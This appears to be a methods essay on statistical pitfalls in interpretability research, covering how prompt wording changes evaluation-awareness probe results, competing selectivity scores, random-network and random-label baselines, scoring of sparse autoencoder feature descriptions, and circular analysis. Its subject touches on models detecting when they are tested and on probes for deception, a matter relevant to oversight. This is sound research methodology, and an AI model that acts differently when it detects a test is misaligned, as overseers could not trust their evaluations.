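Even a balanced, crossed contrast set depends on how its sentences are worded. To present a task as a test, a researcher might write "This is a benchmark question", "Human graders will score your answer" or "You are in a supervised trial". Most researchers pick one wording and report one score. If an equally reasonable wording would have given a different score, part of the result comes from the wording.

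### Sentences are a sample

Psychologists who study language ran into this problem decades ago. Suppose 50 people respond faster to 20 nouns than to 20 verbs. The usual statistical test treated the people as a sample from a larger population, but treated the 40 words as the only nouns and verbs of interest. A few unusually easy nouns could then produce a "noun advantage" that would persist with new people but disappear with new words. Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explain in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* that words and sentences nearly always have to be treated as a sample, because a language has far too many for any experiment to include them all.

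Clark's remedy combined a test across people with a test across words. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that allowed for variation among only people or only words could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

Brain imaging researchers made the same mistake with pictures. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 experiments and found that 63 should have treated their stimuli as a sample. They then reanalyzed scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three simple shapes. Under the standard analysis, the amygdala's stronger response to faces had a z-score of 26, which is overwhelming evidence. Allowing for variation between pictures reduced it to 2.8. The z-score for the difference between angry and fearful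 faces fell from 3.3 to 0.7, too small to distinguish from chance.

Even the fusiform face area no longer showed a significant preference for faces in this dataset, because its response varied so much from one face to another. Twenty faces and three shapes are too few to establish the preference, so the result isn't evidence against it, and many other experiments have found it with other pictures. Scanning more people wouldn't have helped much, since they would all have seen the same 23 pictures.

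### Splitting a score into its sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, measures how much each choice in a procedure contributes to the scores. A researcher first decides what the scores should compare, such as students or language models. Everything else that could reasonably have been different, such as the examiner or the wording of a question, is a facet. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of analysis. The first estimates the variance due to each facet, and the second uses those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more examiners, questions or wordings.

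In a simulated example from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), three language models rate 120 written requests for politeness and appropriateness, five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. When one model repeats its ratings with the same wording, agreement is about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But a single rating has a reliability of only 0.74 once wording and choice of model count as sources of error. Five repeats raise that only to 0.78, because repeating a measurement reduces only the errors that change between repeats. Four ratings spread over two wordings and two models raise reliability to 0.88.

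The most troublesome source of error is usually an interaction, where a wording affects some models' scores differently from others'. Adding 0.05 to every score leaves the models' ranking unchanged, but a wording that raises one model's score by 0.05 and lowers another's by 0.05 can reverse it. A researcher who used only that wording could not detect the reversal.

### Thirty-six ways to ask the same question

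Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied this theory to evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six evaluation framings, such as a certification exam, a leaderboard and a trial watched by an oversight team, and six deployment framings that described real use, such as a private chat or a request from an app. Noël paired every evaluation framing with every deployment framing and put identical task text inside both. This gave 36 wordings of the contrast, and one difference-of-means direction per wording for each model.

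Noël then tested how well each direction separated 400 new prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labeled as testing and half as deployment. The score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. Noël's main results come from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The three wordings below share one evaluation framing, the supervised trial, and differ only in the deployment framing.

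| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation of score with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| An app sending a routine request | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first wording would have reported that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who used only the third would have reported that they are less aware. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 wordings and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Noël could hold any of the twelve framings fixed and reverse the sign by changing the framing on the other side.

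Four points can easily produce a strong correlation by chance, so Noël checked whether each wording's trend was repeatable. Noël split the 400 prompts into random halves and computed the trends separately in each. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the halves' smaller size. The trends therefore depend much more on the wording than on which test prompts Noël used. The check can't show that a wording's trend would hold for other models of the same sizes, since both halves used the same four models.

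Noël later repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. In each family, the correlation was again positive for some wordings and negative for others, ranging from −0.62 to nearly +1.00 in Qwen3 and from −0.84 to nearly +1.00 in OLMo-2. The signs were less evenly split this time. In OLMo-2, 83% of the wordings gave a positive trend, so a researcher who picked one at random would miss that trend about one time in six.

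The directions also changed with the wording. In ten models from four families, directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all wordings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% was specific to the deployment framing.

The figure of 0.9995 is weak evidence of reliability because the design almost guarantees it. Each task appears in both framings, so it cancels in the subtraction. Even a single task gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the direction from the full set. When Noël ran the same check on a published contrast set whose questions vary in wording, the cosine for a single question was only 0.14. A researcher who tested stability only by changing the tasks could be very confident in a direction that mostly reflects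 one choice of words.

### Why more test items barely help

The reliability of a comparison between models is

R = M / (M + W/k + I/n + E/(kn))

where k is the number of wordings and n is the number of blocks of test items. The four variances are:

- M, the differences between models that remain after averaging over wordings and items. This is what the researcher wants to measure.
- W, the interaction between wording and model, or how far different wordings favor different models.
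- I, the same interaction for items, or how far different test items favor different models.
- E, everything left over, including noise.

R is 1 if all the variation comes from real differences between models, and researchers often aim for 0.80. The formula leaves out any effect that a wording has on all models equally, because this doesn't change their ranking. A researcher comparing a model's score with a fixed threshold would have to include that effect.

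Noël plots the variances without listing their values, but the published reliability figures imply them approximately. If M is 1, then W is about 46, I about 3.4 and E about 33. Noël divided the items into four blocks, so for one wording

R = 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4/4 + 33/4) ≈ 0.018

Of the 56 units in the denominator, 46 come from W. More items can't reduce that term, because n doesn't appear under it.

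| Wordings | Blocks of items | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |

With one wording, reliability stays close to zero no matter how many items are used. As the number of wordings grows, W/k shrinks and the number of items starts to limit reliability, which is why it reaches only 0.54 in the last row. By the same calculation, reaching 0.80 on these four models would take about ten times as many items and about 280 wordings.

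Differences between the models account for only 0.8% of the total variance in the scores, which also includes the effects that wordings and items have on all models equally. The share is small partly because the four models are so alike, with scores that span just 0.023 when averaged over all the wordings. No procedure can reliably rank models that hardly differ, and comparing very different models would take fewer wordings.

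### Where the figure of nine comes from

Noël recommends about nine wordings, far fewer than 280, by assuming that models really differ as much as their published scores do. The published scores for these four models span 0.102, more than four times the span of Noël's averages. If W, I and E stay the same, M would have to be about 27 times as large as Noël measured for nine wordings to reach 0.80.

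Noël calls this the charitable reading, and it is probably too charitable. The published scores come from a single contrast set, so their spread already includes some of the wording effect that averaging is supposed to remove. The OLMo-2 results better support a number of this size. Those models differed more, and the variances measured on them imply that ten wordings are needed.

The formula also assumes each wording is an independent draw, but Noël's 36 wordings reuse six framings on each side. When Noël accounted for this, the requirement rose from nine wordings to 56 evaluation framings. Nine wordings is best read as a minimum for models that differ substantially.

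All of these numbers are imprecise because they come from so few models. Four models leave three degrees of freedom for estimating M, and Noël gives no confidence interval for the reliability of 0.018. Such intervals can be wide. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed safety benchmarks with five models and estimated a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. In Noël's three families, the reliability with one wording and one block of items was 0.012, 0.067 and 0.263. The interaction between wording and model was larger than the differences between models in every family, and that finding is better supported than any of the exact values.

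### Do all the wordings describe the same thing?

Noël wrote the framings to differ from one another, which makes W larger than it would be for a set of close paraphrases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this kind of analysis assumes all the wordings measure the same thing. A leaderboard and a session with live human supervisors are both evaluations, but a model could reasonably respond to them differently. The private-chat framing also describes an ordinary person going about their day, which has nothing to do with testing. The analysis may therefore count some real differences between kinds of evaluation or kinds of use as error.

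Noël answers that the correlations from two published studies fall inside the range that the 36 wordings produced. But that range covers nearly every possible correlation, so almost any published value would too. A better test would use several paraphrases of each framing and measure how much of W comes from the paraphrases and how much from the kind of situation. If paraphrases alone could reverse the trend, the problem would be worse than Noël's experiment shows. If they couldn't, researchers could report separate results for, say, leaderboards and supervised trials.

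Either way, a researcher who uses one framing can't claim a result about evaluation in general.

### Scores that a meaningless direction can reach

Adding more wordings to a contrast can't fix a confound in the test set. In the Situational Awareness Dataset prompts, the testing examples are artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment examples are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier only on how often each word appeared, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. Any direction that tracks format can therefore score well, a problem Devbunova found with other benchmarks.

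Noël then measured how well a direction could score without containing any information about evaluation. The published contrast set consists of questions with two possible answers, and the usual direction is the average difference in activations between the answers. Noël flipped the sign of each question's difference at random before averaging. This keeps the same questions and calculation but removes the distinction between evaluation and deployment.

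Across four models and two prompt layouts, these content-free directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the two classes differ so much that many arbitrary directions partly separate them. The score also uses the best layer and ignores the sign, so chance performance is well above zero.

For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211. The content-free average was 0.148 in one layout and 0.206 in the other, and the released code doesn't record which layout produced the published score. With a passing threshold of two standard deviations above the content-free average, one model passed in the first layout and two different models passed in the second.

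The models may still represent being tested despite these results, because a direction can contain real information about evaluation and still score no better than a random one on a test set this easy to separate. Noël's claim is about the measurement method. Determining what the models represent would take a different kind of experiment, such as steering.

High reliability wouldn't rule out the format explanation either. In Kishore's simulation, the language models favored longer requests, and this bias made their ratings more consistent with one another. Averaging over wordings could likewise give a very reliable measure of whether a prompt is multiple-choice.

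### The two scaling studies

Noël reanalyzed two studies of how evaluation awareness changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters and reported that awareness rises steadily with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest, and in Qwen2.5 it went up and down.

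The upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remained after the one correction Noël could apply. Larger models tend to have more layers, which gives them more chances for one layer to score well by luck. Subtracting an estimate of that advantage lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël didn't rerun the 15 models with content-free directions or with other wordings, so the trend hasn't been put through the two tests that caused the most problems elsewhere.

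Manek's main finding was that the best-scoring layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. In Qwen2.5, it was 97% of the way through the 3B model but only 2% of the way through the 14B model. Noël found that scores are nearly the same across many layers, so small changes in the data can move the best layer a long way. Resampling the items moved the best layer across 26% of the layers in the median case and 83% in the worst. The position of a single best layer is therefore too unstable to establish the shift, though the shift may be real.

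Noël attributes the two studies' disagreement about size to wording. That is doubtful, because both studies report using the same contrast set of 203 entries, from the research behind *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. The studies tested different models and may have laid out the prompts differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Noël's experiment shows that changing the wording can reverse a trend with size, but not that it did so here.

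Another possible explanation is a problem with the data files. Two of the released files seem to have their layers and items swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is correct. Noël contacted both groups about this, but the paper doesn't report a reply.

### What to report

Researchers should write several framings for the target prompts and several for the control prompts, pair each target framing with each control framing, and publish the score for every pair. If they varied only the target framings, which describe evaluation, the result would still depend on a single description of ordinary use. An average score is useful for ranking models, but it would have hidden that 21 of Noël's wordings led to one answer and 15 to the other.

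The framings need to cover the situations the conclusion is about. Kishore suggests deciding in advance what must stay the same and asking two experts to confirm that the wordings are equivalent. For evaluation awareness, the experts could check that every evaluation framing describes a test and that no deployment framing introduces a new topic.

Researchers should report each score beside the average and spread of scores for content-free directions, computed in the same way. They should also publish the details of their procedure, including the layers, tokens and prompt layout they used. Noël tried 12 procedures that all fit the published descriptions, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, changing only the invisible characters that mark line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

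## Turning activations into a selectivity score

For each unit, feature or direction, a contrast set produces two lists of activations, one from the target prompts and one from the control prompts. Researchers reduce the two lists to a single selectivity score. At least six formulas are in common use, and the choice among them can change which of two features scores as more selective.

### Six scores for two features

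Suppose a researcher has two candidates for a deception feature, A and B, and runs the model on five deceptive answers, five honest factual answers and five passages of fiction. These are the (invented) activations:

| Prompts | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| Honest factual answers | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 |
| Fiction | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 |

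Feature A misses two of the lies but responds very strongly to the other three. Feature B responds moderately to every lie and weakly to honest answers.

Write a and b for the average activations on the target and control prompts, u and v for the variances of the two lists, and n for the number of prompts on each side. The six scores are:

- the raw difference, a − b
- the index, (a − b)/(a + b)
- the t statistic, (a − b)/√((u + v)/n)
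- Cohen's d, (a − b)/√((u + v)/2)
- AUROC, counting ties as half
- precision at a threshold, the share of prompts above the threshold that are targets

| Score | A, honest controls | B, honest controls | A, fiction controls | B, fiction controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | **6.0** | 3.0 | **4.0** | 0 |
| Index | **1.00** | 0.43 | **0.50** | 0 |
| t statistic | 2.4 | **6.7** | **1.3** | 0 |
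| Cohen's d | 1.5 | **4.2** | **0.8** | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | **1.00** | **0.70** | 0.50 |
| Precision above 2.5 | **1.00** | 0.83 | **0.75** | 0.50 |

With honest answers as the controls, A ranks above B on three of the six scores, but B ranks higher on t, d and AUROC. Switching the controls to fiction puts A first on all six, even though the activations on deceptive answers stay the same.

The raw difference depends on a feature's scale. If B's activations were all three times as large, its raw difference would be 9, higher than A's, but B would separate lies from honest answers no better than before.

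The index is unaffected by scale but depends heavily on where zero is. A gets 1.00 because it never responds to honest answers, but a feature that responded to one lie in a thousand and nothing else would also get 1.00. Adding 10 to all of B's activations would lower its index from 0.43 to 0.11 without changing the gap between the two lists. The index also breaks down for ordinary units because their activations can be negative, and averages of 1.0 and −0.9, for example, give an index of 19.

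Cohen's d divides the difference in averages by the typical spread within each list, which is why the erratic feature A scores poorly. The t statistic equals d multiplied by √(n/2), where n is the number of prompts per side, so the two rank features identically when every feature gets the same prompts. But t also grows with the number of prompts. A large t is evidence that the averages differ, though the difference may be small. For example, a feature with a d of only 0.1, whose two lists overlap almost completely, reaches a t of 5 with 5,000 prompts per side.

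Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d to choose a layer for steering. They calculated it along the difference-of-means direction at each of 22 layers. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the highest d recovered a median of 97% of the improvement available from the best layer. They used the same prompts to build the direction and to calculate d, which inflates d, but the inflation matters less for comparing layers than for reporting how well a direction separates new prompts.

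AUROC uses only the order of the activations, so a feature gets 1.00 if every lie activates it more than every honest answer does, whether the gap is wide or tiny. AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, so readers can't tell from A's score of 0.80 that A catches 60% of the lies with no false alarms on honest answers, which might make it the more useful detector of the two.

Precision doesn't count the lies a feature misses, and it depends on the ratio of honest answers to lies in the prompts. B activates above the threshold of 2.5 on five lies and one honest answer, so its precision is 83%. If there were 99 honest answers for every lie, and B still activated on the same share of lies and the same share of honest answers as before, its precision would be about 5%.

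It therefore helps to publish the activations themselves, or at least a histogram for each set of prompts. If there is room for only two numbers, AUROC and the share of targets caught at a stated false-alarm rate cover most of what a reader needs.

### Selective units in image networks

Researchers studying image networks had this disagreement earlier. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?*, compared several selectivity measures on the units of AlexNet, which sorts photographs into categories. One was the index above, with the category that activates the unit most as the target and all other categories as the control. Another was precision, the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one category.

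Both measures gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. Units that looked like detectors for a single kind of object missed most examples of it, responded to many other things, or both. The researchers found the same problem in two other networks, including units that earlier work had described as object detectors. They recommended using measures such as hit rates and false-alarm rates instead.

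Feature A, for example, has a perfect index and perfect precision against honest answers, but it misses two in five lies. Labeling an SAE feature from the tokens that activate it most has the same weakness as precision, because the researcher never sees examples of the concept that leave the feature inactive.

Even a unit that is selective on every measure may not matter to the network. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained image networks with an extra term in the objective that raised or lowered the units' selectivity index. In one network, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about two percentage points. In another, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by over two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

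These experiments show that a network can do well without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has, since it was trained under different pressure and may solve the task differently. In a follow-up, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found that selective units appeared during the first few passes through the training images, and that switching them off did much more damage then than later. Some of the selectivity in a finished network may therefore be left over from early training.

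### What a score has to beat

Researchers usually compare an AUROC with 0.5 and a difference with zero. These baselines are right when the researcher tested one feature chosen in advance, but otherwise they are usually too easy to beat.

Shuffling the labels is one way to make the comparison fairer. The ten deceptive and honest answers in the example can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. A difference as large as A's requires all three of its 10s to fall in the target group, which happens in 21 of the splits, or 8.3%. Only the real split, 0.4% of the total, gives a difference as large as B's, so B's difference is stronger evidence than A's even though it is smaller.

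But a researcher with an SAE might search 16,000 features. Even if none of them were related to deception, about 60 could show a result as rare as B's. In a fair test, the researcher repeats the whole search after each shuffle and compares the best real score with the best shuffled one.

The best-known warning about running many tests at once is a 2009 fMRI study of a dead salmon. Bennett and colleagues showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 appeared to respond. The threshold allowed one false positive per thousand tests, so a handful were likely by chance. None remained after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

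Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used random labels to check the top 1% of units from their grammar contrast. Across 67 grammatical phenomena, the units selected from each half of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%. When the researchers used only grammatical sentences and randomly labeled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap was 1.03%, about what random selection would give.

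This is good evidence that the selection was not due to chance differences between the sentences. But shuffling the labels can't rule out a confound, because it breaks their link to the confound as well as their link to the concept.

### Random labels that a probe can learn

A probe needs a different kind of random label, because a flexible classifier can do well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing which word has which. They then defined

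selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Probe selectivity describes the probe and the activations together, so it is a different quantity from the selectivity of a unit or feature. When it is low, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
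| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so it could have learned much of the part-of-speech task by memorizing too. Selectivity also ranked the layers differently than accuracy did. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher there (31.4).

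The control works because the same words appear in both training and test sentences. If a researcher gave every deceptive or honest prompt its own random label, a probe could learn nothing that applied to new prompts and would score about 50%, however flexible it was. The researcher could instead give each topic or template a random label and use that label for all its prompts. A probe that does well on this task can recognize topics or templates, and it may be doing the same on the real task.

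### Random directions and random features

Noël found that directions with no relevant content could nearly match published scores for evaluation awareness. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained classifiers on SAE features for four tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic. Average accuracy was 75% with 20 well-chosen features from GPT-2 and 48% with 20 features picked at random. The random features still did better than guessing because almost any set of features carries some information about the text, so the 75% is best compared with the 48% rather than with guessing.

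*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same idea to whole SAEs, comparing fully trained ones with versions that kept some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing the model's behavior by editing features.

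These results are stronger evidence against the scores than against the SAEs, because trained features might be much better than the random versions in ways that none of the three scores measures. There is also direct evidence of a problem with the SAEs, at least on artificial data. In a synthetic test with known true features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variation in the activations.

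### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can build a closer equivalent of the dead salmon by giving a network random weights. It has the same architecture and reads the same text, but it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running every interpretability method on networks like this and turning the comparison into a test. If B is the number of random networks, then

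p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one)/(B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p of 0.048, the lowest that B = 20 allows.

The first test used a linear probe on BERT, an older language model, to tell whether a film review was positive. The probe did far better than guessing on every layer. But it didn't do significantly better on any layer than the same probe trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

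This result is surprising, since BERT certainly learned something about sentiment. The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations. Averaging these patterns over a review preserves some information about which words it contains, and words such as "awful" and "wonderful" are often enough to classify it. The probe's success on BERT is therefore poor evidence that BERT computes sentiment. The comparison with random copies doesn't show that BERT fails to compute it, especially with only 1,000 sentences, and BERT's advantage over those copies did grow in the later layers.

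The trained models did better on the other two tests. For parts of speech, BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat guessing. The third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. By the end of the network, random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers beat the random baseline by about 25 standard deviations.

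What to randomize depends on the claim being tested. Randomizing everything tests whether training mattered at all, while randomizing everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything to what the embeddings already provide. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of the same model can do it.

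Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have trouble meeting even this standard. As McCann recounts in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), SAEs trained on random transformers get similar interpretability scores to those trained on real ones. (A transformer is the kind of network behind nearly all current language models.) The interpretability scores measure how well a short description predicts when a feature is active.

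In a thread about the result on the forum LessWrong, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter gave the plausible explanation that an SAE trained on a random network still finds features that respond to a single token, which are the easiest features to describe. The commenter also described a feature that tracks position in the text and said an SAE would not find it in a random transformer. If that is right, SAEs trained on real models contain richer features, but an average score does not account for how hard each feature is to describe. The comparison would be fairer after removing the single-token features from both kinds of SAE.

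### Random text makes vague labels look accurate

Scores for feature descriptions use their own contrast set. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called detection, in which a language model is given a feature's description and some passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. The targets are passages that activate it, and the controls, or negatives, are usually random passages that don't.

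*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature from earlier work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", even though the description "stop" got a high score. If one passage in 2,000 contains the word, the chance that at least one of 50 random negatives contains it is about 2.5%, so "stop" and the exact description will almost always get the same score. If the 50 negatives are instead near misses about bus stops and stop signs, the exact description still gets everything right, while "stop" is wrong about every negative.

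EleutherAI, a research group that publishes widely used scoring software, warned that random negatives are a weak test of whether a description is too broad, and proposed taking negatives from passages that activate similar features. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) chose negative sentences that closely resemble the activating ones and found that these better exposed descriptions that are too broad.

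Delisle and Tan measured the gap in eight language models. They took 100 random features from each model's SAE, had Qwen2.5-32B write a one-sentence description of each, and had a Mistral model use the descriptions to predict which passages activated the feature. The near misses were passages where the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. The table gives the AUROC for four of the models and the average across all eight.

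| Model | Random negatives | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Average of eight | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The descriptions lost about 40% of their apparent accuracy above the chance level of 0.5. When the two language models swapped roles, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Random negatives also made the models look more different than near misses did. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.08 higher than GPT-2 on random text, but the two were level on near misses.

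The choice of negatives can also change which method looks better. Delisle and Tan compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained after removing the direction along which the activations vary most. For the 100 most influential features in Qwen-2.5-7B, with Mistral writing the descriptions, the modified SAE scored 0.70 on random negatives and the ordinary one 0.59, but both scored about 0.62 on near misses. When Qwen wrote the descriptions, the modified SAE kept most of its advantage on near misses, so the result also depended on which model wrote the descriptions.

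An accurate description can still score low on near misses. McCann reanalyzed 722 features that human experts had labeled for an earlier project and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, spread over two models and many layers. If two features in the same SAE both respond to plural nouns, in slightly different contexts, the label can be true of both without distinguishing them. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, had similar difficulty separating features with related themes in Llama 3.1. Researchers can report scores on both near misses, which test whether a description identifies one feature, and random negatives, which test whether it gets the general subject right.

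### Scoring a description without reading it

The way software builds the test items sometimes gives away the answers. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features.

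In passages that activate the feature, the software marks only the tokens with fairly strong activations, an average of 1.9 per passage. In the negatives, it marks random tokens, as many as have any activation at all in a typical activating passage, an average of 3.6. A rule that was given the number of marks in the negatives and only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. On 500 new features, a rule that had to infer the number from the marks was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

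The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut. Their answers did not follow the number of marks, and the one model Chen retested without the clue scored about the same. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score of 84% is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the description can get 97% on the same test.

Scores also depend on other parts of the procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and their phrasing. On all four scoring methods they tried, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. For detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one random draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as expected by chance.

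Chen suggests comparing any score of this kind with two baselines. One is the best rule that ignores the description, applied to the same items, and the other is the same judge with the descriptions shuffled so that each feature gets another feature's description. Chen tried this on 49 features, using passages cut at random points so that their layout gave no clues, and asked the judge to predict each token's activation. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with the wrong ones.

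## Keeping selection and testing apart

Double dipping, also called circular analysis, makes features look more selective than they are. It is easy to do by accident because choosing features and then measuring them look like separate analyses.

### How a search collects noise

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) base their argument in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* on the fact that every measurement is partly real effect and partly noise. Researchers who keep the voxels with the largest difference between two conditions will keep some where the real difference is large and some where noise happened to increase the difference. If they then measure the difference in the same data, they count that noise as part of the effect, whereas only the real differences recur in new data.

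The team demonstrated this with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or, in a second task, whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scans to pick voxels that distinguished any two conditions, then split the scans in half, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task more than 90% of the time, but the same procedure did about as well on random numbers. When they picked the voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. Accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that result had come entirely from the selection. The classifier still identified the type of object about 75% of the time, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

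Double dipping can mislead even when the region is real and the search is statistically sound. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located it by subtracting D from A, properly correcting for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B in the same data. The region appeared to respond significantly more to A than to B in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a valid test would have given that result in about five.

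They also read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42%) had at least one circular analysis, and another 20 didn't describe their methods well enough to judge. The distortion may have been small or may have affected only a side result, so the team didn't conclude that 42% of the papers were wrong.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues first ask whether selection is necessary, because researchers can often report every voxel and correct for the number of tests. They advise researchers who do select voxels to measure the effect in independent data, or to measure something that the selection can't bias. Friston and Henson had proposed the second option, choosing voxels by the sum A + B and testing the difference A − B. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that this can fail when the design is unbalanced. If there are many more measurements of A than of B, the average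 for B is noisier, so voxels with a high sum will tend to be ones where noise raised B. The same problem would arise if a researcher used 500 harmless prompts and 50 harmful ones to pick a language model's most active features. Some of those features would appear to respond more strongly to harmful prompts only by chance.

### Correlations too high to be true

The error became widely known through a dispute about personality. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that brain activity seemed to predict people's traits better than it could. Two noisy measurements can't correlate perfectly, even if the things they measure do. On average,

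observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where reliability is how well a measurement agrees with a repeat of itself. Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality questionnaires at about 0.8 and that of fMRI at 0.7 or less. Even a perfect relationship should then give a correlation of no more than about 0.75. But one experiment had reported 0.88 between brain activity and distress at being rejected, and another had reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

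Vul and colleagues asked the research teams behind 55 articles how they had calculated correlations between brain activity and a trait, and 53 replied. Of these, 28 had searched for voxels whose activity correlated with the trait and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these 28 articles.

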